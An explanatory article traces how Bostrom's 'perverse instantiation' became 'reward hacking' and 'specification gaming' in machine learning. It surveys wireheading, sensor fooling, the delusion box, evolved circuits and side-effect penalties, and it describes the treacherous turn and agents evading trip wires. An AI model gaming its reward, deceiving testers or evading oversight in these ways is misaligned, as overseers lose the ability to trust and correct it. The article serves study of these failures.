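# How perverse instantiation became reward hacking and specification gaming in machine learning

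## What did "perverse instantiation" mean?

Perverse instantiation is a term from the philosophy of artificial intelligence for when a machine achieves the goal its makers gave it, but in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the term to a machine far more capable than any human, and argued that such a machine could wipe out humanity while satisfying a harmless-looking goal. Machine-learning researchers later found the same kind of failure in much weaker systems and renamed it, first as reward hacking and then as specification gaming. The idea is ancient. *Superintelligence 12*, a December 2014 reading-group guide to the book, compares it to wishes granted by genies and to the story of King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for and could no longer eat.

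### Agents, rewards and proxies

In computer science, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. An objective function is a formula that scores the results, and designers build or train the agent to maximize the score. If a school buys a tutoring program that picks exercises for each pupil, the program is the agent, and its objective function might be the class's average mark in the next test.

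Reinforcement learning can produce such a program without anyone spelling out the right choices by hand. The program tries some exercises, receives a number called the reward (here, the change in the pupils' marks), and adjusts itself to make choices that led to high reward more often. It gets no information about why a choice was good. The objective function is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Much of the field assumes that this kind of reward signal can express any goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, as one of the three dogmas.

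The school wants children to learn. Marks are a measurable proxy for learning, and a decent one as long as nobody works on the marks directly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure which tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once they make it a target. Teaching to the test is a mild form of this. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* describes an extreme form, in which an AI with the task of improving schoolchildren's marks gives them the answers beforehand, so the marks go up without anyone learning anything.

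### From smiles to the reward signal

In his eighth chapter, Bostrom defines perverse instantiation as a superintelligence meeting the criteria of its final goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a means to another goal (an instrumental goal). Perverse instantiation is one of what he calls malignant failure modes, which are ways an AI project can fail that end in human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

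His examples read like an exchange between an optimistic programmer and a superintelligence. In one, the programmer proposes the goal "make us smile", thinking of jokes and good company, and the superintelligence paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beam. On Bostrom's account, nothing has malfunctioned. A paralysed face smiles more constantly than an amused one, so paralysis achieves the stated goal more fully than joking does, and an AI that ranks plans by that goal will rank paralysis higher. That ranking is all he needs to mean when he writes that the AI "prefers" the perverse method.

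So the programmer adds a clause forbidding direct interference with facial muscles. The AI then stimulates the part of the motor cortex that controls those muscles, which produces the same fixed smile. The clause rules out one method but doesn't change how outcomes are scored. Similar methods still score well for the same reason paralysis did, and there are too many of them to list.

The programmer now gives up on outward signs and sets the goal "make us happy". Bostrom supposes that somebody has managed to define happiness in code, which he regards as a difficult problem. The AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom considers even this inefficient, since a superintelligence might instead copy human minds into a computer, give them the digital equivalent of a euphoric drug, record one minute of the experience and replay it for ever on fast hardware. Provided the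 copies count as "us", this yields much more pleasure than electrodes do. People do value happiness, but the goal fails because it specifies nothing else, and most people want to be happy about something. Giving the AI a conscience fails too, because an AI whose goal is to avoid the pangs of guilt can remove whatever part of itself produces them.

The last example in the series is closest to engineering practice, because programmers can write the goal of maximising total future reward, discounted over time, directly in code. The trainer plans to reward good behaviour, but the AI short-circuits the reward pathway and holds the signal at its maximum. Bostrom calls this wireheading, a word he credits to the science-fiction writer Larry Niven, who had in mind real experiments on electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres.

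A later chapter has the mathematics. In compact form, a reinforcement learner at step *k* picks the action

$y_k = \arg\max_{y} \; E[\, r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m \mid h_{<k},\, y \,]$

where the *r*'s are the rewards from now until the final step *m*, $h_{<k}$ is everything the agent has done and perceived so far, and *E* is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The trainer and the task appear nowhere in the expression. Reward reaches the agent as part of its input, so an action that forces a high number into the input is worth as much as one that earns it. While the agent is weak, the trainer controls the channel and good behaviour is the only way to the number. A strong enough agent can take the channel over. Bostrom does describe a way round this, which is to replace the rewards with a utility function, a score over the agent's entire history, that marks down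 any history with signs of self-deception. But then somebody has to write that function, and he thinks the task looks forbiddingly difficult.

In milder cases, the agent leaves the reward circuit intact and fools the sensor that feeds it. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, imagines an AI that gets reward whenever its cameras show a big pile of paperclips and learns to stare at photographs of one instead. He suggests that several reward signals from different senses might be harder to game at once, though he concedes this probably helps less against a system that can redesign itself.

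Although none of this proves that every goal has a perverse instantiation, Bostrom claims that people find it much easier to convince themselves that they have a safe goal than to find one, and that their failure to think of a loophole is poor evidence that a much shrewder mind would also fail. In an endnote on the related problem of confining an AI, he suggests a rule for this sort of overconfidence. Someone who has been certain *N* times that a system was now safe, and wrong every time, should give the next assurance a probability of at most 1/(*N* + 1) of being right. Under this rule, the programmer who was wrong about smiles, the repaired version and happiness should give the next goal at most a one in four chance of being safe.

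### Infrastructure profusion

Bostrom thinks wireheading could be dangerous, because an agent that has its reward signal at the maximum still has a future signal to protect. It can always find a use for another backup system or for more computers to watch for threats. He calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment that serves its goal and ruins humanity's prospects as a side effect.

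Infrastructure profusion differs from perverse instantiation in the source of the harm. With the frozen smiles, the outcome that satisfies the goal is itself the disaster, whereas in infrastructure profusion the makers may get exactly the result they asked for but be killed by the means of getting it. Bostrom's clearest example is an AI that converts the Solar System, people included, into computing hardware to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis (at the time an open problem about prime numbers), even though the answer itself is harmless. His paperclip factory AI shows both failures, since the surplus of paperclips counts as perverse instantiation and the sprawl of factories as infrastructure profusion.

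In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher treats infrastructure profusion as one form of perverse instantiation. The book's distinction between the two seems worth keeping, because even a perfectly worded description of the desired result could lead to runaway construction of infrastructure.

Bostrom argues that asking for less does not help either. An AI that must make at least a million paperclips never becomes entirely certain that it has made them, so each extra one slightly raises its chance of success. If it must make exactly a million, it can keep recounting them and build ever larger computers to check its own reasoning. If the designers let it stop at the first plan with a 95% chance of working, the first plan it thinks of may be the all-out one, which also passes that test. These arguments assume an agent that loses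 nothing by carrying on, and Bostrom allows that an agent whose goal penalised wide-ranging effects on the world might behave differently. Danaher admitted that he did not know what to make of these arguments, because outlandish possibilities might or might not become probable with an advanced AI, and it is hard to say what standard of plausibility should apply. His complaint is fair, since the reasoning concerns what an ideal maximiser would do and gives no estimate of the chance that anyone builds one.

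### Five claims under one name

The definition on its own is quite thin. Most of the idea's force comes from the argument around it, which makes five separable claims:

1. The machine meets its goal against the intent of the people who set it.
2. Those people did not foresee the route.
3. The machine may know what they meant.
4. Its conduct while it is weak gives no warning.
5. The result is catastrophic and nobody can correct it.

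The definition makes only the clash between goal and intent explicit, and Wolf-Brenner argues that even this is too vague to use. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, it made a move that it rated a human only one in 10,000 likely to play. Its designers had not intended that move and could hardly have done so before the program's search found it. If "unintended" were enough, most of what makes AI useful would count as perverse. This is a good objection to using the term loosely, but Bostrom wrote "violates", and once people see an outcome, they can usually tell whether it violates their intentions or was merely unintended. A designer who wants to win at Go has every reason to welcome a strange winning move, but nobody who asked for smiles would accept paralysis. Wolf-Brenner adds that the fault lies with the programmers, just as a vegetarian who never mentioned their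 diet cannot blame a friend for putting ham in their sandwich. That may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't make the outcome any better.

The claim about foresight is clearest in a story from the same chapter, where an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy finds an unanticipated method, again involving electrodes. Danaher argues that programmers would miss such methods because human habits of thought filter out options that seem absurd before anyone considers them. Bostrom also gives real evidence that doesn't involve superintelligence, from experiments with evolutionary algorithms, which generate designs by random variation and keep the best scorers. One of them had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor that engineers thought indispensable. It turned the tracks of its circuit board into an aerial and amplified the signals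 of nearby personal computers. The researchers at first concluded that the circuit should not work. The algorithm found this design without understanding anything, so the claim about foresight requires less intelligence from the machine than the other four claims do. It also has the firmest support.

Bostrom largely agrees that a superintelligence would realise what its programmers had in mind: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Knowing what they meant is therefore useful to it only as a means to that goal, for instance to help it pretend to share their purposes until they can no longer switch it off. This argument relies on what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

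The main question is whether a system's goal stays separate from everything else the system learns. Danaher reports Richard Loosemore's objection that the whole scenario assumes a style of AI that developers need not adopt. Petersen argues that even "maximise paperclips" is too underspecified to program in advance (do staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long?), so a superintelligence would have to learn its final goals. He argues that learning them amounts to reasoning about them, and that ethics can enter through this reasoning. Bostrom partly agrees. He imagines an agent whose goal is to realise whatever values somebody has written down and sealed in an envelope, and points out that it would have strong reason to find out what the envelope contains. On his view, a machine's understanding of the intended values guides its conduct when the designers have made those values its goal, which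 they have not done with "make us happy".

Bostrom uses a separate term, the treacherous turn, for the claim that an AI's early conduct gives no warning, and he describes two mechanisms. In the first, an AI with unwelcome goals pretends to be safe, behaving well under test because good behaviour gets it released. In the second, the AI deceives no one. It gives its sponsor helpful answers and earns money because it knows no better way to please him, until it works out that it could implant electrodes in his brain. The second mechanism fits perverse instantiation better because it requires only that more capable agents have more options.

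If a dangerous machine would pretend to be safe and produce the same good record as a safe one, testing can hardly ever reassure anyone. Danaher warns of the "significant epistemic costs" of arguing this way. "No warning" also slightly overstates Bostrom's position. In his endnotes he allows that misbehaviour during development does show that something is wrong, and that there is a vulnerable moment when an AI has first thought of deceiving its makers but has not yet begun to hide the thought.

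The claim that depends most on superintelligence is that the result would be catastrophic. Bostrom writes that it is "game over for humanity" if a machine with one of these goals also gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. Such a failure can happen at most once, because it leaves no opportunity to try again. He was not very worried about the search programs of his own day, including the circuit-builders, because they were far too weak to discover a plan for taking over anything. When a program of that sort satisfies its goal in the wrong way, somebody notices, switches it off and rewrites the goal.

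## How did "reward hacking" enter machine learning in 2016?

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and four other researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine-learning system, and it named one kind of accident reward hacking. Engineers who caught a program scoring well in the wrong way could usually fix the score and carry on, but the paper argued that such failures have general causes and deserve research of their own. The researchers wanted problems that laboratories could already run experiments on.

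### Where the design goes wrong

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrate each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Sometimes the designer has written down the wrong objective function. A cleaning robot may then cause a negative side effect, such as knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room and the objective doesn't mention vases. Or it may engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting the objective itself. If it earns reward for an office free of visible messes, it can disable its own camera or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

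In other cases the designer can recognise good work but can't check it often. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would help, but the robot can't ask about every object, so it has to learn from a few answers and many hints that are easier to get.

The remaining accidents happen because of how the system learns, even though its objective is right. A robot experimenting with ways to mop may push a wet mop into an electrical socket. A robot that learned its job in an office may do something dangerous on a factory floor.

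The sorting matters because more data and better training should reduce mistakes of learning, but a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". If anything, a better learner will find the flaw more reliably. The line between a wrong objective and one that is slow to evaluate is less sharp. When designers train the robot on "is there any visible dirt on the floor?" because a proper inspection takes hours, they have in effect given it a wrong objective, and Amodei and colleagues accept that such easily checked signals make reward hacking worse.

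Their definition covers any objective function with a clever, easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They call this a generalisation of wireheading, and it also covers agents that don't tamper with their reward signal. If the robot earns a point for every mess it cleans up, for example, it might tip over bins to give itself more work. It would then earn every point by cleaning a real mess, without touching the signal.

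Earlier writers classified these problems differently. Bostrom counted wireheading as an example of perverse instantiation. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, treated the two as separate problems, distinguishing machines that corrupt their own reward from machines that take an order like "make all people happy" too literally. Yampolskiy credits the term "perverse instantiation" to a 2011 work by Bostrom, so it is older than *Superintelligence*. Using one name for both problems makes sense for an engineer, who in either case sees a high score and no useful work, but it can hide the fact that they call for different solutions. A better-worded goal gives some protection against literal interpretation but none against a robot that can change its own score.

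### Six sources of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues name six causes that would lead even a careful designer to write a bad objective. They think looking for such causes is more fruitful than blaming every bad objective on carelessness.

Reward hacking can arise when an agent only partially observes its goal. Most reinforcement learning assumes that the agent experiences its reward directly, but an office-cleaning robot has to judge from a camera whether the office is clean. Its designers may therefore reward it for seeing few messes, which it can achieve by closing its eyes. In theory, some reward defined only on the robot's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. But that reward would have to account for the robot's history (for example, that it saw coffee on the carpet at nine, hasn't mopped since, and shut its eyes at ten), and Amodei and colleagues consider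 such rewards prohibitively hard to use in practice.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a miniature version of this robot. It moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt and one a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and take it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, but it can't detect dirt under rugs. After 500 training episodes on the sensor's signal, the robot had covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin. It scored 23 out of a possible 24, though a robot that never moved would score 20. Osei also compared two hand-written policies over 20 random layouts. The one that always hid dirt averaged 24 on the sensor and the one that always took it to the bin averaged 23.9, so the sensor gave a learner no reason to prefer removing dirt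 to hiding it.

**Complicated systems.** More complex programs tend to have more bugs, and the reward function is part of the program. It might contain a buffer overflow, a bug that lets data overwrite memory beyond the space set aside for it. An agent that discovered this could use it to get an extremely high reward. Nothing in its training distinguishes exploiting the bug from any other way of earning reward. Amodei and colleagues point to *Super Mario World*, a video game in which players have found ways to execute arbitrary code while playing.

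**Abstract rewards.** Some goals, such as a tidy room, are too abstract to write as a formula, so designers train a neural network to recognise them. Such networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that produce confident but wrong answers. Suppose a network that scores photographs for tidiness gives its highest score to a strange arrangement of chairs. Few people would arrange chairs that way, so testing might never reveal the error, but a robot that searches for high scores could find it.

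**Goodhart's law.** A designer notices that the robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and decides to reward it for using bleach. Amodei and colleagues give no figures, but some invented ones show how this goes wrong. Say that cleaning a room takes half an hour and 0.1 litres of bleach, and that the robot gets 10 points per litre. If it cleans *n* rooms and wastes *w* litres, its reward is

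$R = 10\,(0.1n + w) = n + 10w$

As long as the robot wastes nothing, its reward equals the number of rooms it cleans, and the measure looks perfect. But each wasted litre is worth as much as ten clean rooms. If the robot has an eight-hour shift and a cupboard with 20 litres of bleach, it could do any of the following:

| Conduct | Rooms cleaned | Bleach used | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean normally | 16 | 1.6 litres | 16 |
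| Clean with twice the bleach | 16 | 3.2 litres | 32 |
| Pour the whole supply down the drain | 0 | 20 litres | 200 |

The middle row shows that the robot can arrive gradually at pouring bleach down the drain, because wasting a little already raises its reward and wasting more raises it further. The designer couldn't have discovered the problem by collecting more records of ordinary cleaning, because nobody in those records pours bleach away.

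An advertising system can create a feedback loop by displaying popular adverts in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, which make those adverts count as more popular, so a brief burst of interest can make an advert permanently dominant. Clicks, which were meant to measure usefulness, then mostly reflect which adverts the system has already promoted.

**Environmental embedding.** Textbook reinforcement learning treats reward as coming from the environment. In reality, a physical object such as a sensor or a set of transistors has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it. For example, an agent playing a board game might alter the sensor that counts the score. This is wireheading in the strict sense, and Amodei and colleagues expect it to be especially hard to prevent. They worry most about cases in which a human gives the reward, because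 the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

These sources of reward hacking overlap a good deal. Amodei and colleagues describe feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law, and Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, call short-circuiting the reward signal "a rather extreme instance" of the same law. The robot that closes its eyes could be described as another instance, since the number of messes it sees is a decent guide to the number that exist until it is rewarded for seeing few. The list is therefore more useful for finding where reward hacking might arise than for classifying it.

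### Ten remedies and their limits

Amodei and colleagues present their ten remedies as preliminary ideas and describe the problems they expect with most of them. Nine of the ten try to make the reward harder to exploit, isolate it from the agent, or remove the benefit of exploiting it.

One proposal would make the reward function harder to fool by turning it into an agent that looks for situations the learner rates highly but a human would rate badly. This agent would have to be in some sense more powerful than the learner. Designers can also train a learned reward function to resist adversarial examples, although these are only one kind of hack. Or they can combine several rewards, as Petersen also suggested, perhaps by counting only the lowest. The robot might then have to satisfy a camera, a smell sensor and the office manager at the same time. But one bad behaviour may raise all the scores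 together. For example, the robot might satisfy all three by hiding a mess under a rug and using air freshener.

Careful engineering can help keep the agent away from its reward. Engineers can verify and test the software, and isolate the agent from the code that computes the reward. Amodei and colleagues don't expect this to catch every bug. Another option is to train the reward function in advance and then freeze it so that the agent can't influence it, but then nobody can improve it later, which may create other vulnerabilities. They also suggest blinding the agent to how its reward is produced. They mention no drawback to this, but there seems to be one, because an agent can find a hack by trial and error without understanding why it works.

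One remedy for reward hacking is to reward an agent for what it plans to do. A penalty may not work once the agent has replaced its reward function, but designers can still penalise the plan to replace it. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who knows they would enjoy an addictive drug once they took it but doesn't want to become an addict. A related idea is to make the agent indifferent to certain variables, so that it pursues reward without trying to change the reward function or manipulate people. It is difficult to identify the variables that people care about, as opposed to imperfect measurements of them.

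The simplest way to reduce the profit is to cap the reward. Amodei and colleagues think a cap can discourage long shots with enormous payoffs, but it can't stop the robot from closing its eyes, which earns an ordinary full score. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a close relative of capping and found a further problem. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of up to 1. It also had three artificial needs that could grow over time, and it earned extra reward for relieving them. If $D_t$ is the combined strength of the needs at step *t*, the extra reward for each step is the drop in $D$, and over an episode of *T* steps the drops add up to

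$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$

because the needs start at a combined strength of 0.75 and can't fall below zero. Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all its needs at once. On each of the 200 layouts checked, an agent could earn more than 0.75 by completing the task, so an ideal maximiser would use the reset once or twice and still go to the goal. The agents that Metoyer trained with the reset action learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without it. Their behaviour stayed close to random. In one set of runs, charging 0.1 for each reset was enough to restore the task every time.

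The cap limited the reward agents could get from tampering, but that easy reward seems to have stopped them from learning anything better. Strictly, this falls outside the 2016 definition, since the agents came nowhere near maximising their objective. The experiments used only small puzzle worlds and a single learning algorithm, so it is hard to say how far the result carries over.

The tenth remedy, the trip wire, detects hacking rather than preventing it. Designers deliberately leave a plausible loophole and stop the agent if it exploits it. Amodei and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent could recognize the trip wire and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but they mention it only as a limitation of a diagnostic tool.

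If designers already know the loophole, they can do better than any of this. Osei retrained the rug-laying robot with a penalty for each patch of dirt it covered and for any dirt it was still carrying when time ran out. Whatever dirt the robot deals with ends up delivered, covered or stranded on board, so over an episode

gain in sensor score = deliveries + exploits

and the penalty matches the gap between the sensor's verdict and the truth exactly. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. It also needed recorded examples of honest cleaning, because random exploration seldom hits on the whole sequence of picking up dirt, finding the bin and emptying the load. The equation holds because Osei could list every exploit, which is feasible in a world with six possible actions. In a real office the same approach would probably run into the trouble that Bostrom's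 programmer had after forbidding the AI to touch facial muscles.

### The delusion box

Amodei and colleagues observed that work on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical. Much of the theory they cited concerned machines far more capable than those of 2016. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey started from I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly improve themselves. He argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise reward, a goal humans do not share. Dewey proposed instead an agent that has many candidate utility functions and learns from evidence how much weight to give each. Yampolskiy objected that such an agent might learn to value the wrong thing.

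Amodei and colleagues took their proposed experiment from Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Ring and Orseau imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between an agent and the rest of the world. Each step goes like this:

1. The agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a small program for the box.
2. The world responds to the ordinary action with an observation. For a reinforcement learner, this includes a reward between 0 and 1.
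3. The box runs the agent's program on that observation.
4. The agent receives whatever comes out.

At first the program passes everything through unchanged. But a reinforcement learner can write a program that replaces every reward with 1, and Ring and Orseau worked out when it would do so. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, if we generously assume that a world without a box pays the full reward. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

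$P > \dfrac{1}{2 - \bar r}$

An agent that expects to earn half the maximum reward by doing the task as intended will therefore switch once it is more than two-thirds sure the box is there.

Ring and Orseau considered three other agents. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes will program the box to show the goal as achieved. An agent that tries to predict its observations will program the box to produce something predictable. The third agent, which seeks knowledge, is the only one that mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing new about the world from a message it wrote itself. These are idealised agents that no real computer could run, and Ring and Orseau offered arguments more often than strict proofs. According to the online encyclopaedia entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI, the theoretical agent on which they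 based theirs.

Their 2011 paper also gives a more ordinary example. If you reward a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping that it will explore, it will soon learn that driving in circles works best. The robot does this without tampering with its sensors, so the paper had already described, in passing, the broader idea that Amodei and colleagues would call reward hacking.

Wireheading was still the centre of attention in May 2016, when Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, discussed a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program is clever enough to make its sensors always report a win. Their solution was to let the agent treat reward as evidence about what its makers value, and to forbid any action after which its predictions of reward disagree. With its sensor stuck on "win", the program would predict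 a reward of 1 for certain from the sensor, but only some of the time from its beliefs about which positions count as winning, so the action would be forbidden. They left open how to give an agent suitable beliefs.

### The circuit that became a radio

As evidence from working systems, Amodei and colleagues cited an evolved circuit that Bostrom had also used, described in Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). The full experiment is a better example of reward hacking than the short version suggests. Layzell wanted an evolutionary algorithm to connect ten transistors into an oscillator that ran at 25 kilohertz. Preliminary trials scored circuits only on the frequency and strength of their oscillation, and evolution made no progress because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. So Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if the signal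 was just noise.

That credit was a proxy, and the circuits that picked up radio signals from nearby computers earned it without being real oscillators. The signals happened to be steady enough to score well during the test, which lasted two-thousandths of a second, but an oscilloscope showed that their frequency was jumping about. Even so, 10 of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some of these circuits had odd dependencies, and a few stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on the next bench.

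Bird and Layzell were delighted with the radio, even though Layzell had asked for an oscillator. They were interested in how evolution produces new senses, and the circuit had acquired one that nobody had designed.

Yampolskiy describes an older example, a program called Eurisko that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s. Eurisko could modify its own rules for judging success. Lenat sometimes left it running overnight and found in the morning that it had rated making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and had then done nothing for the rest of the night. One of its rules got a high rating by adding its own name to the list of rules responsible for good results. Lenat moved the scoring code to where Eurisko could not modify it, a fix that Amodei and colleagues would have classed as careful engineering.

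People therefore knew about the behaviour long before 2016, but they had other names for it. Ring and Orseau wrote about shortcuts and short circuits, Yampolskiy about counterfeit utility and literalness, and Everitt and Hutter about wireheading and self-delusion. Amodei and colleagues put "reward hacking" in quotation marks when they define it and credit nobody with coining it. The phrase may have circulated earlier in conversation or online, but their paper probably established it in machine learning.

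### How much of Bostrom's claim is in the definition?

The 2016 definition contains only one of the five claims in Bostrom's argument: that the system meets its goal against the intent of the people who set it. The definition doesn't require surprise, although "clever" hints at a route that nobody foresaw, and Amodei and colleagues write elsewhere of unanticipated behaviour. Osei built the rug loophole on purpose, and the robot that used it was still hacking its reward.

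The definition also applies whether or not the system understands what its designer wanted. It includes a circuit of a few transistors, which can't understand anything, and would include a superintelligence that understood its designer's wishes perfectly but ignored them.

It also doesn't address whether good early conduct can mislead people. Amodei and colleagues expect testing to expose many hacks in simple systems, though they add that some go undetected inside a larger system. A hack also doesn't have to be catastrophic. In their example, an advertising system loses some revenue until somebody replaces it. They warn that an agent that has found an easy source of reward "won't be inclined to stop", but the warning doesn't establish whether people could stop it.

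## What did "negative side effects" take over from the older idea?

Negative side effects involve things the objective function leaves out, such as the vase that the cleaning robot knocks over while crossing the room, whereas reward hacking exploits something the function includes, such as visible mess. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short-circuit sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance.

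Amodei and colleagues describe the general problem as indifference. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives everything else a weight of zero, so an agent that maximises it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. They expect the disruption to be bad on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a random change is more likely to make them worse than better.

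### Obstacles and raw materials

Bostrom's infrastructure profusion rests on the same indifference. The AI could turn the Solar System into computers without any hostility towards people, as long as its goal gave them no weight. But whereas the robot breaks the vase only because it is in the way, Bostrom's AI does its damage by gathering resources. Almost anything can serve as a resource, so removing obstacles wouldn't prevent the harm. The AI also has no natural stopping point, because another computer can always make its answer slightly more certain, while the robot gains nothing by breaking more vases once it has crossed the room.

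Amodei and colleagues' proposal to "penalize influence" comes close to covering resource gathering, though they don't discuss it under this heading. They want an agent to avoid positions from which it could easily do harm, even if it never does any. For example, a cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. A stock of factories and computers is also a kind of influence, so a good measure of influence would count it.

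The measure they consider is empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's choice of actions can carry about its future state. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and one with the key has more. They point out two flaws in using it as a penalty:

- **It measures precision, not impact.** A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses is either pressed or not, so it adds only $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If somebody nearby writes down ten of the agent's yes-or-no choices, the notes can turn out in $2^{10}$ ways, which gives the agent ten bits of influence over a piece of paper.
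- **It can reward destruction.** An agent that smashes the vase now can no longer choose whether to smash it later, so its empowerment falls.

The power button is the more worrying case for infrastructure profusion, because a system could control enormous resources through a few coarse switches and incur almost no penalty.

### Compared with what?

A more direct approach is to penalise change. The simplest version bases the penalty on how far the current state of the world is from the state in which the agent started. This fails as soon as anything else changes the world, because the agent can then lower its penalty by preventing those changes too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* with a simulated sushi restaurant, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The robot could reach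 its goal equally quickly whether or not it touched the dish. Under two of the three measures of change they tried, it took the dish off the belt, because the customer would change the world irreversibly by eating the sushi.

Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the future that results from the agent's behaviour with the one that would have occurred if it had been passive. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot is no longer penalised for it. But passivity is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops its motors while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan is constant if the description records "fan on" and always changing if it records the angle of the blades.

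The following year, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the problem into a standard test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A robot moves around a small board, earning 50 for reaching a goal and losing 1 per step. A box blocks the way. If the robot pushes the box down into a corner, nobody can get it out again, but a slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where it can still be moved back. A hidden score, which the robot never sees, deducts 10 from the reward if the box is in a corner. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the board, the short route earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while the longer one earns 43 on both. Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning programs on their set of boards. Both became good at maximising the visible reward but did badly on the hidden scores, as expected, since they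 had no mechanism for avoiding side effects.

### A penalty on a six-square board

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability, which charges the agent for states of the world that it has put out of reach. At each step the agent receives

$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$

where *r* is the reward for the task and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty itself is

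$d(s; s') = \dfrac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$

Here *s* is the actual state, *s′* is the baseline state, and *S* is the set of all possible states. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. The "max" means that only losses of reachability count.

Take an invented board of six squares, with the same rewards as in the box test:

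| Start | Vase | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| floor | floor | floor |

A state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase. The vase is intact in five states, because the robot can't enter the vase's square without breaking it, and broken in six. The robot can reach all 11 states from the start (we let it leave the goal square again), but only six once it has broken the vase. The baseline is a robot that stands still, so the penalty *d* is 5/11 on every step that ends with a broken vase.

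| Route | Steps | Task reward | Sum of *d* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 2 | 48 | 10/11 | 48 − 0.91β |
| Round the vase | 4 | 46 | 0 | 46 |

The robot goes around the vase whenever β is greater than 2.2, even though nobody has told it about vases. The penalty doesn't forbid breaking things, so a robot with a large enough reward for making an omelette will still break the eggs.

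Averaging over all the states makes the penalty depend on the amount of damage. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could get back to its starting state, so they penalized breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. They fail the box test because pushing the box in either direction makes the exact starting state unreachable. Even if the robot pushes the box back, it ends up on the wrong side of it. The penalty is at its maximum on both routes, so the robot takes the short one. With relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' robot chose the longer route, because pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable.

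### Putting the vase back

Sometimes the task is to prevent something that would otherwise happen. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the robot gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. If the baseline is a world in which the robot has done nothing since the beginning, the vase soon breaks in that world, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The robot can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

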